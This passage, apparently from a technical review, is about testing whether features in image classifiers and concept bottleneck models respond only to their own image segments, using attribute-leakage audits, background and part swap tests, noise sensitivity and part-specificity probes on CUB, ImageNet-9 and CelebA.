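- **Majority voting.** If most photographs of a species show males, an attribute found only in females disappears from the labels of the whole species.
- **Annotator error.** Some annotators marked attributes of parts that the photograph doesn't show.

In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator marked an attribute that the class-level label omits. In the rest (roughly 6% of all pairs), the class-level label includes an attribute that the annotator did not mark. Some of those photographs don't show the part that the attribute describes. If the label is "black wing" and no wing is visible, the model can reduce its training error only by using other content in the image, so training directly pushes the wing score to respond to that content.

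De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, show that a model can classify images well using meaningless labels if each label is tied to certain classes. They studied VLG-CBM, which assigns each attribute to certain classes and uses an object detector to look for it only in images of those classes. When they replaced the attribute names with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the resulting model almost matched an ordinary network's 76.7% accuracy on CUB while using only one or two phrases per prediction. If a phrase can be positive only in images of one species, learning the phrase is nearly the same as learning the species. When they had the detector look for every phrase in every image, accuracy dropped substantially. The same happened with real attributes.

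The usual CUB labels are less extreme. Koh and colleagues kept only attributes present in at least 10 species after the vote, so no single attribute identifies a species, although the full set of 112 does.

Instance-level labels weaken the incentive to recognise the species but do not remove it. Saralajew and colleagues trained a CBM on these labels, and its scores matched the instance-level test labels 80% of the time and the class-level labels, which it was not trained on, 84% of the time. This may be because individual annotators' errors averaged out during training, leaving what is typical of the species. The model may also have predicted typical attributes that were not visible, since it was being trained to classify species at the same time.

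### How much the attributes reveal about the species

CBMs and CEMs trained on class-level labels classify the species correctly in more than 70% of CUB test images. To test whether the visible attributes could explain this accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues trained logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees on the true instance-level attributes of each photograph, without the image. The best accuracy was 37.5%, compared with 0.5% for guessing among the 200 species. The researchers left out the class-level attributes because the full set is enough to identify the species.

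The 37.5% is a reference point that a grounded model could exceed, for two reasons. First, the attributes contain annotation errors, and cleaner ones might identify more species. Second, a score can carry more detail than a yes-or-no label. For instance, two species may both have the label "brown wing" although one has a darker wing. A score that reflects the shade would help separate them using only content from the wing. A gap of more than 30 points still needs an explanation.

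The extra information may also be useful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that when the list of attributes is incomplete, a model often needs some leakage to be accurate and to respond well to a user's corrections. Saralajew and colleagues agree and regard CUB as such a case. But a wing score that depends on the head is still misleading about the wing, even if leakage improves the species prediction.

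### The audit's common template

To find out how species information enters the scores, Saralajew and colleagues used their BagNet model for named attributes as a template whose parts they could exchange. After the backbone, a further set of layers, called a head, computes the vector *zᵢ*(*u*, *v*) for each attribute *i* at each grid position (*u*, *v*). With *pᵢ* as the learned vector for the attribute, the score is the best match in the image, which the audit crops around the bird:

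*sᵢ* = max over (*u*, *v*) of cos(*zᵢ*(*u*, *v*), *pᵢ*)

The cosine depends only on the angle between the two vectors and lies between −1 and 1.

After training, they froze the 112 scores and fitted a linear probe that predicts the species only from them. Species information therefore cannot bypass the scores, whereas in a CEM some of it does. The probe's accuracy doesn't show which pixels the species information came from.

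The table gives their results with class-level labels, averaged over three training runs. "Separate" means each attribute has its own head, and "shared" means all attributes use the same vector at each position.

| Backbone | Heads | Trained to predict | Attribute accuracy | Attribute AUC | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separate | Attributes | 95.8% | 92.9 | 72.1% |
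| ResNet50 | Shared | Attributes | 82.5% | 84.0 | 64.7% |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Attributes | 90.4% | 83.2 | 42.8% |
| BagNet-33 | Shared | Attributes | 77.2% | 70.5 | 20.6% |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Attributes and species | 70.6% | 72.4 | 55.0% |
| BagNet-17 | Separate | Attributes | 84.0% | 80.0 | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | Separate | Attributes | 76.2% | 74.0 | 15.9% |

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a useful check on attribute accuracy. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a weak detector that usually predicts "absent" can still have high accuracy.

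### Receptive field

The receptive field made the largest difference. With separate heads and no training on the species, probe accuracy fell from 72% for ResNet50 to 43%, 32% and 16% for BagNets with windows 33, 17 and 9 pixels wide. The images are 224 pixels wide, so the largest window covers about 2% of the picture. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores comes from outside a local patch.

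Some of the fall must have another cause, because a small window also makes it harder to recognise the attribute itself. A nine-pixel window may show a patch of brown but not the shape of a beak or the pattern of a wing. Attribute accuracy fell from 95.8% to 76.2% over the same range. Smaller windows also lower BagNets' accuracy on other tasks. Brendel and Bethge found that shrinking the window from 33 to 17 pixels lowered top-five accuracy on ImageNet by about 7 percentage points, to 80.5%. Part of the loss in attribute accuracy may reflect an improvement, however, because the test used class-level labels. A model that stopped inferring hidden wings from the species would score lower against those labels.

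The audit's most constrained configuration is BagNet-33 with separate heads and no species training. Saralajew and colleagues note that its 43% probe accuracy is close to the 37% that the true attributes support, but the 43% comes from class-level labels and the 37% from instance-level ones. It is fairer to compare the 37% with the 25% probe accuracy they got after training the same configuration on instance-level labels. Those scores contained less species information than the true attributes do, as one would expect from a model that got only 75% of the attributes right.

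Two networks with the same receptive field can differ in how much they depend on distant pixels. Using their artificial images of triangles and squares, Raman and colleagues compared networks of three to seven layers while holding the receptive field after the last convolution constant. They then searched for the changes outside a shape's position that most altered its score. In the seven-layer networks, such changes could move the score across its whole range, and shallower networks were generally less sensitive. They conclude that depth mattered more than the size of the receptive field. This is consistent with the audit's result, because the receptive field only limits which pixels can affect a feature, while depth seems to influence how strongly those pixels affect it. The pattern may be specific to convolutional networks, because Raman and colleagues didn't find it in networks made only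 of fully connected layers.

In a vision transformer, self-attention can also bring content from elsewhere in the image into a feature. Aniraj and colleagues found that the features of each part contain information about the whole object.

### Shared heads and feature norms

A standard CBM predicts all its attributes from one vector. Saralajew and colleagues found that sharing a head in this way lowered the species information in the scores, from 72% to 65% with ResNet50 and from 43% to 21% with BagNet-33. They had expected sharing to encourage features that help with many attributes at once, which are likely to describe the species. Sharing a head also made the attribute predictions much worse.

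This test can't settle the matter because it uses cosine scores. If one vector has a cosine of 0.9 with each of two attribute vectors, it lies about 26° from both, so the two can be at most 52° apart. "Brown wing" and "striped wing" often apply to the same patch, and with a shared head both can score highly there only if their learned vectors are similar, which makes the attributes hard to tell apart. Separate heads avoid this conflict. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that shared heads work badly with cosine scores, but not what sharing does in a standard CBM, which uses ordinary dot products.

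A dot product also depends on the lengths, or norms, of the vectors:

*sᵢ* = ‖*wᵢ*‖ ‖*g*‖ cos θᵢ

where *g* is the shared feature vector, *wᵢ* the weight vector of attribute *i* and θᵢ the angle between them. If *g* doubles in length without changing direction, all 112 scores double. When *g* summarises the whole image, content anywhere in it can change the length and therefore the wing score.

All versions of the template use cosines, so the sweep did not test this. The evidence comes from a separate experiment on a standard CBM, where the product of the two norms accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the scores. Images with longer feature vectors also tended to have more saturated attributes (correlation 0.575), meaning scores so extreme that changing them further barely affects the predicted probability. Fixing the length of *g* removed this correlation, but the weight vectors grew to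 more than four times their previous average length. Fixing both lengths cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while attribute accuracy hardly changed (82.8% against 81.6%).

The collapse is weak evidence that the norms carry species information, although Saralajew and colleagues interpret it that way. Scores based only on angles can carry plenty of species information, since their own template used such scores and reached 65% in the ResNet50 version with a shared head. The two models also differ in other ways, including how the species classifier was trained. The collapse may have happened because the classifier in the standard CBM had difficulty learning from scores between −1 and 1.

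### Training on the species label

A designer can train the attribute scores alone, or train them together with the species classifier. Joint training minimises

*L* = *L*(species) + λ *L*(attributes)

where λ sets the weight of the attribute labels. The gradient of the species loss then passes through the scores into the network that computes them. If the head helps to identify the species, this gradient can push the wing score to respond to the head, even when doing so makes its prediction of the wing worse.

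In the BagNet-33 template with separate heads, joint training raised the accuracy of the probe that predicts species from the attribute scores, from 43% to 55%. It also lowered the accuracy of the scores on the attributes themselves, from 90.4% to 70.6%.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using a single score for one attribute, such as the narrowing of the joint. They repeated this for ten attributes and compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from the attribute's true value. The oracles' root mean square errors ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while those of the models whose score and grade were trained together ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. A model trained the same way with all ten attributes did only slightly better, at 0.42. Each single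 score must have contained information about the grade that its attribute does not provide. When they trained the scores without the grade, the errors were close to the oracles'.

Joint training does not always make attribute predictions worse. In the original CBM experiments on CUB, Koh and colleagues found an attribute error of 3.1% with joint training and 3.4% without it. Their backbone could use the whole bird, and their labels were class-level, so recognising the species would have reduced both losses. BagNet-33 has to compute each score from one small window, which may be why the two aims conflicted there.

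Removing the species loss does not make a score grounded either. The BagNet model whose wing scores often came from the head was the most constrained configuration, trained only on class-level attributes.

The sizes of these effects can't simply be added up. Saralajew and colleagues report seven of the 16 possible combinations of four backbones, two kinds of head and two kinds of training. They tested joint training only with BagNet-33 and separate heads, for example, so its effect on a ResNet50 whose scores already contain much more species information is unknown. They acknowledge that the grid is incomplete and that changing the backbone may alter more than the receptive field. They therefore treat the sweep as evidence of how species information gets into the scores, without claiming to measure exactly how much of a CBM's accuracy each cause explains.

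## Replacing the content of one segment at a time

Birds with wings and heads of different colours would show whether a "black wing" score depends on the head, but they are rare, so the swap test creates images of them. The tester keeps the content of one segment, replaces the content of another with content from a different class, and checks whether the output follows the kept content or the new content. In the earlier notation, the tester compares *f*(*s*, *r*) with *f*(*s*, *r*′). The tester also needs *f*(*s*′, *r*), because a feature whose output never changes would pass the first comparison.

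### Images made of joined blocks

The test is easiest to interpret on artificial images whose segments are separate blocks with known labels. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made such images by joining a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class has a zero and a car, and every image in the other has a one and a truck, so either block is enough to predict the label. Swapping a block adds no unfamiliar edge, because the training images have the same join as the test images.

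To find out which block a model uses, Shah and colleagues define a randomised accuracy. For a set of pixels *S*, it is the share of correct answers when the content of *S* comes from another image, drawn without regard to the label:

Acc(*S* randomised) = P(*f*(*x̄*ₛ, *x*ᵣ) = *y*)

Here *x̄*ₛ is the borrowed content, *x*ᵣ is the rest of the original image and *y* is the original label. With two equally common classes, half of the borrowed blocks come from the right class, so the result is the average of the accuracy on matching images and the accuracy on conflicting ones. A model that relies only on *S* scores 50%, because it gets every matching image right and every conflicting one wrong. A model that doesn't use *S* keeps its original accuracy. A result of 80% might mean 100% on matching images and 60% on conflicting ones, in which case both blocks affect the decision.

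Shah and colleagues trained four standard convolutional networks on these images, and all reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the digit reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising the CIFAR block had no effect. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the CIFAR block, so that block was not too hard to learn.

An influence too weak to change the predicted label doesn't affect accuracy, so Shah and colleagues also compared the models' raw scores. They found that the distribution of scores was almost the same with original and random CIFAR blocks. Individual scores could still rise and fall without changing the distribution, so a test of one feature should compare scores image by image.

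A network can rely on a shortcut even when other inputs predict the label better. In a second experiment, the inputs were lists of numbers. A single threshold on one number predicted the label with 95% accuracy. Several other numbers predicted it perfectly, but only with a boundary made of many pieces. Networks trained on the harder numbers alone reached 100% accuracy on test data. Networks trained on both kinds reached only about 95%, and fell to 50% when Shah and colleagues randomised the easy number. A wing feature could therefore depend on the head even if the wing would give more accurate predictions.

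### Four blocks, with an upper bound for each

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, extended the images to four blocks by adding SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) to the digit and the CIFAR photograph. They used two classes from each source. In training, all four blocks match the label. Each of four test sets keeps one block informative and randomises the other three, so a model can exceed 50% accuracy only by using the informative block.

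Networks trained in the ordinary way always relied on the digit, whatever their random starting weights. To get models that use other blocks, Teney and colleagues trained many small networks together and penalised any two whose outputs had similar gradients with respect to the input. The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test set. The first row is an upper bound, from networks trained with only the tested block informative.

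| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 models, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 models, with penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models, with penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

This kind of network reaches only 68.7% on CIFAR-10 even when it has nothing else to learn from. Measured against that upper bound, the best model's 61.7% is better than it looks, since it gained 11.7 of the 18.7 points available above chance, or 63%. For SVHN the share is 87%. An assigned feature needs a similar upper bound for comparison, because a weak response to the wing may mean only that the network is bad at recognising wings.

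Each model usually did well on only one of the four test sets. A set of assigned features should show the same pattern, with each feature passing the test for its own segment and staying at chance on the others. However, Teney and colleagues used the test sets to pick the best model for each block, rather than assigning blocks to models in advance. Training produced these specialized models, but finding them still required images in which the blocks disagree.

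### Encoded but not used

A model that scores 50% when only the CIFAR block is informative may have no information about that block, or may have the information but give it no weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these cases with two-part images called Dominoes. The top half shows a zero or a one. The bottom half determines the label and, depending on the dataset, shows a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top half agrees with the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images.

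When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks' accuracy on the worst combination of top and bottom was 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each network's last convolutional features, using images in which all the combinations were equally common. The probe identified the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but did less well for cars and trucks. When even 1% of the network's training images had mismatched halves, the probe came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three datasets.

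A feature encodes information if a probe can recover that information from it. The network uses that information if changing the corresponding content changes the output. Whether a swap detects encoding or use depends on where the tester measures the output. In a Dominoes network, replacing the bottom half of the image changes the vector before the last layer but may not change the predicted label. The assigned feature therefore depends on the bottom half if it is that vector, but may not if it is the final score.

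Kirichenko and colleagues' results on Waterbirds also show why the tester should replace content rather than just remove it. They trained a ResNet-50 on images where the background always matched the type of bird. On test images with all four combinations of bird and background, its accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%. With a plain grey background it was 94%, almost as high as for a model trained without backgrounds (95.5%). Someone who tested only with grey backgrounds would have concluded that the model hardly needs the background, although a conflicting background often changed its answer. Unlike the Dominoes networks, this one was pretrained on ImageNet, where it may have learned to recognize birds.

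Removing content can also mislead in the other direction. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a black top half is not neutral in Dominoes, because a one usually has fewer white pixels than a zero. A model may therefore treat the black half as a one.

A more recent method, SpliCER, aims to encode every part of the image. Farndale, Henderson and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging*. SpliCER trains a network without labels by dividing its output into chunks and training each chunk to match the features of one component of the image, such as one block or one masked region. Using images that each joined a digit to a CIFAR image of a car or truck, Farndale and colleagues trained a classifier on the network's features while randomising the digits. The classifier's accuracy was 64% with ordinary self-supervised training and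 68.4% with SpliCER, which closed about half of the gap to the 72.6% reached by a model trained on the CIFAR blocks alone.

These figures measure what the features encode. Using the digit does not help a classifier trained on random digits, though it could help the classifiers that Shah and colleagues tested. Farndale and colleagues warn that a later classifier can still rely on the shortcut. The scores also describe the whole representation. Each chunk comes from the full image, so the chunk assigned to the car or truck could still contain information about the digit. Testing that would require swapping the digit and measuring that chunk alone.

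### New backgrounds in photographs

Photographs aren't divided into blocks, so the tester has to cut objects out. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this for ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes such as dog and vehicle. An automatic segmentation method separates the object from its background. The tester can then paste the object onto a background from another image of the same class (Mixed-Same) or of a random class (Mixed-Rand).

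The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The table illustrates this for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on photographs from the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
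| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background only, with the object covered by more background | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Across all the networks they tested, Xiao and colleagues found gaps of 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. They found that neither ImageNet's finer classes nor its larger size explained much of the difference.

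The ImageNet-trained network lost 13.9 points when the new background came from the same class, and another 6.0 points (the background gap) when it came from a random class, as in Mixed-Rand. Without the same-class control, the measured drop would have been 19.9 points, more than three times the background gap. Some of the extra 13.9 points comes from the editing, but some may be real dependence on context, since two backgrounds from the same class can be very different.

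The gap is an average over random backgrounds, and some backgrounds can mislead the model much more than average. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the model predict the background's class instead of the object's. More accurate networks tended to be better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they were also less affected when the background changed.

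Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found the same combination in 32 networks. When they painted the object white, a ResNet-18 still named the right class out of 1,000 in 0.89% of images, and the strongest of the seven networks they list did so in 5.88%. Yet stronger networks lost less accuracy when the researchers kept the object and replaced the background with a white or textured one. Both results can hold because a network can get more information from a background when it has nothing else and still depend on it less when the object is visible.

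### Noise on the object or the background

Noise can show which region a model depends on without any cutting and pasting. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected RIVAL10, about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with masks for the object and for 18 attributes such as wings, wheels and floppy ears. They add random noise either to the object or to the background and measure the accuracy in each case. With *a*(fg) as the accuracy under noise on the object, *a*(bg) as the accuracy under noise on the background and *ā* as their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

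RFS = (*a*(bg) − *a*(fg)) / (2 min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*))

A positive RFS means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest difference possible at the same average accuracy, so that models with different overall resistance to noise can be compared. For example, accuracies of 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background give an RFS of 0.20/0.60, or 0.33. Accuracies of 85% and 95% give 0.10/0.20, or 0.50, even though the difference is half as large.

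The results depended strongly on training and class. ResNets trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to the image had the lowest RFS, well below that of ordinary ResNets. Many models were more sensitive to noise around a ship than on the ship.

Moayeri and colleagues also computed saliency maps, which are gradient-based relevance maps, and measured how much they overlapped with the objects. The average overlap was similar across models even though their RFS differed widely. A tester with only the maps would have missed the differences found by adding noise.

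Adding noise to the background can show that a model's accuracy depends on an intact background, but not why. A drop in accuracy on ships may mean that the model used the water as evidence, or that noise in the water disturbed its response to the ship. The second explanation is realistic, because transformers kept much more usable information about the object than ResNets did when the background was plain grey. Replacing the sea with a clean photograph of a street adds no noise and gives the model evidence for a different answer.

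### Measurements from 2026

Recent models still depend on backgrounds, but how much they do varies greatly between objects. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested 40 ImageNet classifiers on eight kinds of object pasted onto eight kinds of background. In the 20 classifiers that Li used to choose the backgrounds, a building behind an airplane lowered accuracy by 51.3 points compared with plain grey, while clouds lowered it by 4.2. For dogs, no background lowered it by more than 2.1 points.

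Li then looked for the pairing that gave the lowest overall accuracy when each kind of object had a different background. Li chose this pairing using half of the classifiers and tested it on the other half with new photographs. Among the 14 classifiers that passed a check for pasting effects, average accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the chosen one. Most of the drop came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Testing an "airplane" feature with random backgrounds could therefore greatly understate how much the feature depends on the sky.

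*Seeing without Looking* (2026) does the reverse for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It replaces an object in the image with a different one and asks whether the original is there, so the correct answer is always no. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes 63% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 50% and InternVL3-8B 37%. Three sizes of Qwen3-VL ranged from 27% to 35%, and the smallest had the lowest rate. These errors show that the answers don't depend reliably on the object, but they don't show whether the models relied on the surroundings or just tend to answer yes.

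### Effects of the editing itself

Cutting out an object can leave a rough edge, and sometimes a thin rim of the old background. The same-class control in ImageNet-9 helps because both sets of images have these flaws. Li added a more direct check by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 such images differed by more than 8 from its number on the originals. Of the 20 classifiers in the second group, 18 passed with the first photographs but only 14 with the new ones. The check measures only the net change, so 20 new errors and 20 new correct answers would cancel out.

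An edit can also have a large effect when the new background is of the same type as the old one. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) measured this on 23,176 composites of birds, using image encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families. It kept the object, its position and its size the same, and measured the change in the margin, which is how far the originally predicted class was ahead. For three encoders, changing the type of background, such as from land to water, moved the margin 1.67, 1.56 and 1.39 times as much as changing to another background of the same type. The same-type swaps, which served as controls, therefore had 60% to 72% of the effect of changing the type. Without these controls, a tester might have attributed all of the change to the type of background.

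Leftover pixels are a problem mainly when the tester removes an object to see what the background reveals. Sehwag and colleagues describe a photograph of several ants in which the annotation covers only some of them. They assume that such errors affect all networks, so they compare each one with a common baseline. This baseline may not be enough, because a stronger network might also recognise the remaining ants better, which could explain part of the rise from 0.89% to 5.88%.

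The removed region can also reveal the object's size. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on objects against black backgrounds, so it could not learn from the backgrounds. When they tested it on images with the object removed, it was right about 23% of the time, twice the 11% expected by chance.

Filling the hole with generated content makes the image look more natural. *ForAug* (2025) and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which swap backgrounds for training, do this. Xiao and colleagues avoided it in ImageNet-9 because a generator that has learned to associate insects with flowers might fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect.

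These flaws matter mainly when the tester wants to know which outside content the feature responds to. They matter less in a test of strict locality, because if the wing's pixels and mask stay the same, any change in the wing feature proves that it depends on something outside the wing, whether that is the new head or a rough edge. Blending the edges changes pixels inside the segment, so a test of locality should use a hard cut.

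### Swapping content for a single feature

The tests on photographs described so far measure the accuracy of a whole classifier, which doesn't reliably show whether one feature responds only to its own segment. A classifier may have a background gap because another feature responds to the sky, even though its wing feature depends only on the wing. Or the wing feature may depend on the head but have so little weight that changing the head never changes the predicted species.

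Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, apply the swap to individual concepts. For a concept such as "fox", they train a linear classifier on the feature vectors at each position of a network's grid, which gives a map of where the concept appears. They then place the object on new backgrounds and measure how well the map matches its outline. Across more than 50 concepts and seven networks, the maps were often less accurate on certain backgrounds, including road scenes.

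Such a bias can come from the examples used to train the concept classifier or from the network's own features. To distinguish these sources, Schwalbe and colleagues retrain the classifier on examples with random backgrounds. If this reduces the bias, the original examples were at least partly responsible, and any bias that remains may come from the network. They found that retraining removed at least part of the bias. For an assigned feature with its own output layer, a tester could retrain only that layer with random backgrounds.

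The swap can also measure how much a feature depends on its own segment and how much on another. Suppose a tester wants to check a "black wing" score against the colour of the head. They take one bird that is black all over and one that is white all over, in similar poses, and make all four combinations of wing and head. The rest of the image and the mask of the wing stay fixed. The scores in this invented example are raw ones, before their conversion to probabilities, so a positive score means "black wing":

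| | Black head | White head |
|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| White wing | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Changing the wing from white to black raises the score by 2.0 with a black head and by 2.5 with a white one, an average of 2.25. Changing the head from white to black raises the score by 2.5 with a black wing and by 3.0 with a white one, an average of 2.75. The score responds to both segments, but more to the head. Someone looking only at the predicted labels would see just one error in four, on the white wing with the black head.

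If *f*(*w*, *h*) is the score for wing *w* and head *h*, with B for black and W for white, the two effects are

- wing effect = ½ [*f*(B, B) − *f*(W, B) + *f*(B, W) − *f*(W, W)]
- head effect = ½ [*f*(B, B) − *f*(B, W) + *f*(W, B) − *f*(W, W)]

A feature that is strictly local to the wing has a head effect of exactly zero for every pair of birds. The effects should be calculated from raw scores, because probabilities barely change once a score is saturated. Raw scores may also be easier to divide between regions. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

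The tester repeats this for many pairs of birds and averages the results. Positive and negative changes can cancel, so the average size of the change matters as well as its direction. A control swap gives the black bird the head of another black bird. If that changes the score by 0.8 on average, much of the 2.75 must come from the colour of the head or something that varies with it. The tester must report the control result separately, not just the ratio of the main result to it, because a ratio of 1 could mean that the feature barely responds to the head or that it responds strongly to any new head.

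*Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses pairs of this kind from ImageNet-9, matching each Mixed-Same image to a Mixed-Rand image with the same object in the same place. It repeats the comparison with the background removed, to check that the result doesn't depend on one particular new background. Tests of whole classifiers can also use scores instead of accuracy. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) analyses the probability that 72 models assign to the correct class on ImageNet-9. For models with 1,000 classes, it adds up the probabilities of all the classes in the correct group.

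What the swap can reveal depends on how the feature gets its input. With early masking and a fixed mask, any nonzero head effect points to an error in the code. With late masking, the head effect measures how much the backbone's mixing of regions affects the score. If the feature is a vector, the tester can measure how far the swap moves it, although later layers may not use that change.

Body parts are harder to swap than backgrounds. A new head has to fit the bird's pose, size and lighting, and the annotated keypoints in CUB can help the tester find suitable pairs of images. It is best to replace only one region per test. If the tester replaces the head, body and background together, they can tell from a change in the score that the feature is not local, but not which region caused the change.

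Replacing a whole wing changes its colour, pattern and shape at once. A large wing effect therefore shows that the score responds to the wing, but only an edit that changes the colour alone can show that it responds to colour.

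## Testing whether a feature carries information about other segments

Swapping heads requires editing the images, and the edits can affect the result. A linear probe avoids this problem because it uses only the original photographs. If the probe can predict the colour of a bird's wings from its head feature, the head feature contains information about the wings.

### Predicting wing attributes from the head feature

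Aniraj and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark. They used the 248 CUB attributes that describe a single body region: the back, belly, breast, head, legs, tail or wings. The masks came from PDiscoFormer, a network that learns to divide objects into parts without part labels. Its parts have no names, so they matched each part to the regions whose keypoints it covered often enough. One region can match several parts.

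They then used a frozen backbone to extract a feature vector for every part of every image. For each part, they trained a linear classifier to predict all 248 attributes from that part's vectors alone. The head's classifier therefore had to predict wing colour and tail shape without the vectors for the wing and tail.

They measured each classifier by its mean average precision (mAP). For each attribute, the classifier ranks the test images by the score it gives them. Average precision is 1 if all the images with the attribute come first, and roughly equal to the share of images with the attribute if the ranking is random. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for a group of attributes, such as all the wing attributes.

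Part specificity (PS) compares the right parts with the wrong ones. For a body region *g*, it is

PS(*g*) = (1/|*K*⁺|) Σ₍ₖ ᵢₙ ₖ₊₎ mAP(*k*, *g*) − (1/|*K*⁻|) Σ₍ₖ ᵢₙ ₖ₋₎ mAP(*k*, *g*)

*K*⁺ is the set of parts that match the region, *K*⁻ is the set of all other parts, and mAP(*k*, *g*) is the mAP for predicting the region's attributes from the vectors of part *k*. Suppose the wing vectors predict wing attributes with an mAP of 0.40, while the head, belly and tail vectors reach 0.38, 0.36 and 0.34. The last three average 0.36, so the specificity for the wing is 0.04. The overall score is the mean specificity over all regions. A score near zero means the other parts predict a region's attributes about as well as the matching parts do.

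### Why the comparison needs early masking

Specificity can also be low without any leakage between segments, because head and wing colours are correlated in birds.

Aniraj and colleagues therefore calculate specificity twice for each backbone, using the same part masks and attributes: once with late masking and once with early masking, which blocks attention between the parts in every layer. With early masking, the head vector depends only on the head's pixels and the outline and position of its mask, so the accuracy of predicting wing colour from it shows how much the natural correlation contributes. If specificity is much lower with late masking, the backbone has probably mixed information between the parts. They treat the early-masked score as an upper bound for that backbone.

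The late-masked vector is an average of patch tokens, while the early-masked vector is a class token that has attended only to its own part. Some of the gap could come from this difference rather than from when the mask is applied. Using an average of the isolated patch tokens as the early-masked vector would remove the difference, and might also allow an early-masked test of backbones that have no class token.

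The backbones learned from whole images, so their vectors for isolated parts may be less informative in general. This would probably hide leakage rather than imitate it, because the results for the right and wrong parts would both move towards chance and the difference between them would shrink.

### Results for nine backbones

The table gives the part specificity of each backbone on CUB and CelebA. For CelebA, Aniraj and colleagues used 32 attributes of eight regions, such as the hair, eyes and mouth. The last four backbones use training methods that should encourage more local features.

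| Backbone | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
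| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

Early masking raised specificity for all seven backbones that allowed both tests. Aniraj and colleagues report an increase of about threefold on CUB and tenfold on CelebA. On CUB, DINOv3's score rose by a factor of 3.7, but the other six rose by only 1.2 to 2.5 times.

The smallest gap is MAE's on CUB, 0.033 against 0.040, mainly because its early-masked score is the lowest in the column. Its late-masked score is ordinary, so the small gap is weak evidence that learning to fill in missing patches keeps bird parts separate. If a backbone's vectors predict bird attributes poorly, specificity will be low with either kind of masking, because even the right part does little better than chance. On CelebA, early masking raises MAE's score about fourfold, so its features seem to mix parts.

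The gap is larger on CelebA because its attributes are less closely related. Aniraj and colleagues point out that the colours of a bird's head and wings are likely to go together more consistently than wearing a hat and smiling. An isolated head can therefore predict wing colour better than an isolated mouth can predict a hat, which leaves less room for leakage to raise the score on CUB. The late-masked scores are similar on the two datasets, so the larger gap does not mean that backbones mix information between segments more in faces than in birds.

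Scores also differ in size between the two datasets. In a related experiment with a trained late-masked model, Aniraj and colleagues got an mAP of 72.0% on CelebA and 34.7% on CUB. A difference of 0.05 is therefore a larger proportion of the score on CUB.

Training for local features helped only in some cases. SelfPatch had the best late-masked score on CUB and SAM had the best on CelebA, but SAM tied for the worst on CUB. Aniraj and colleagues suggest that SAM's training images, which came with segmentation masks, contained many faces. Newer backbones were not always better either. DINOv3 scored lower than DINOv1 on CUB.

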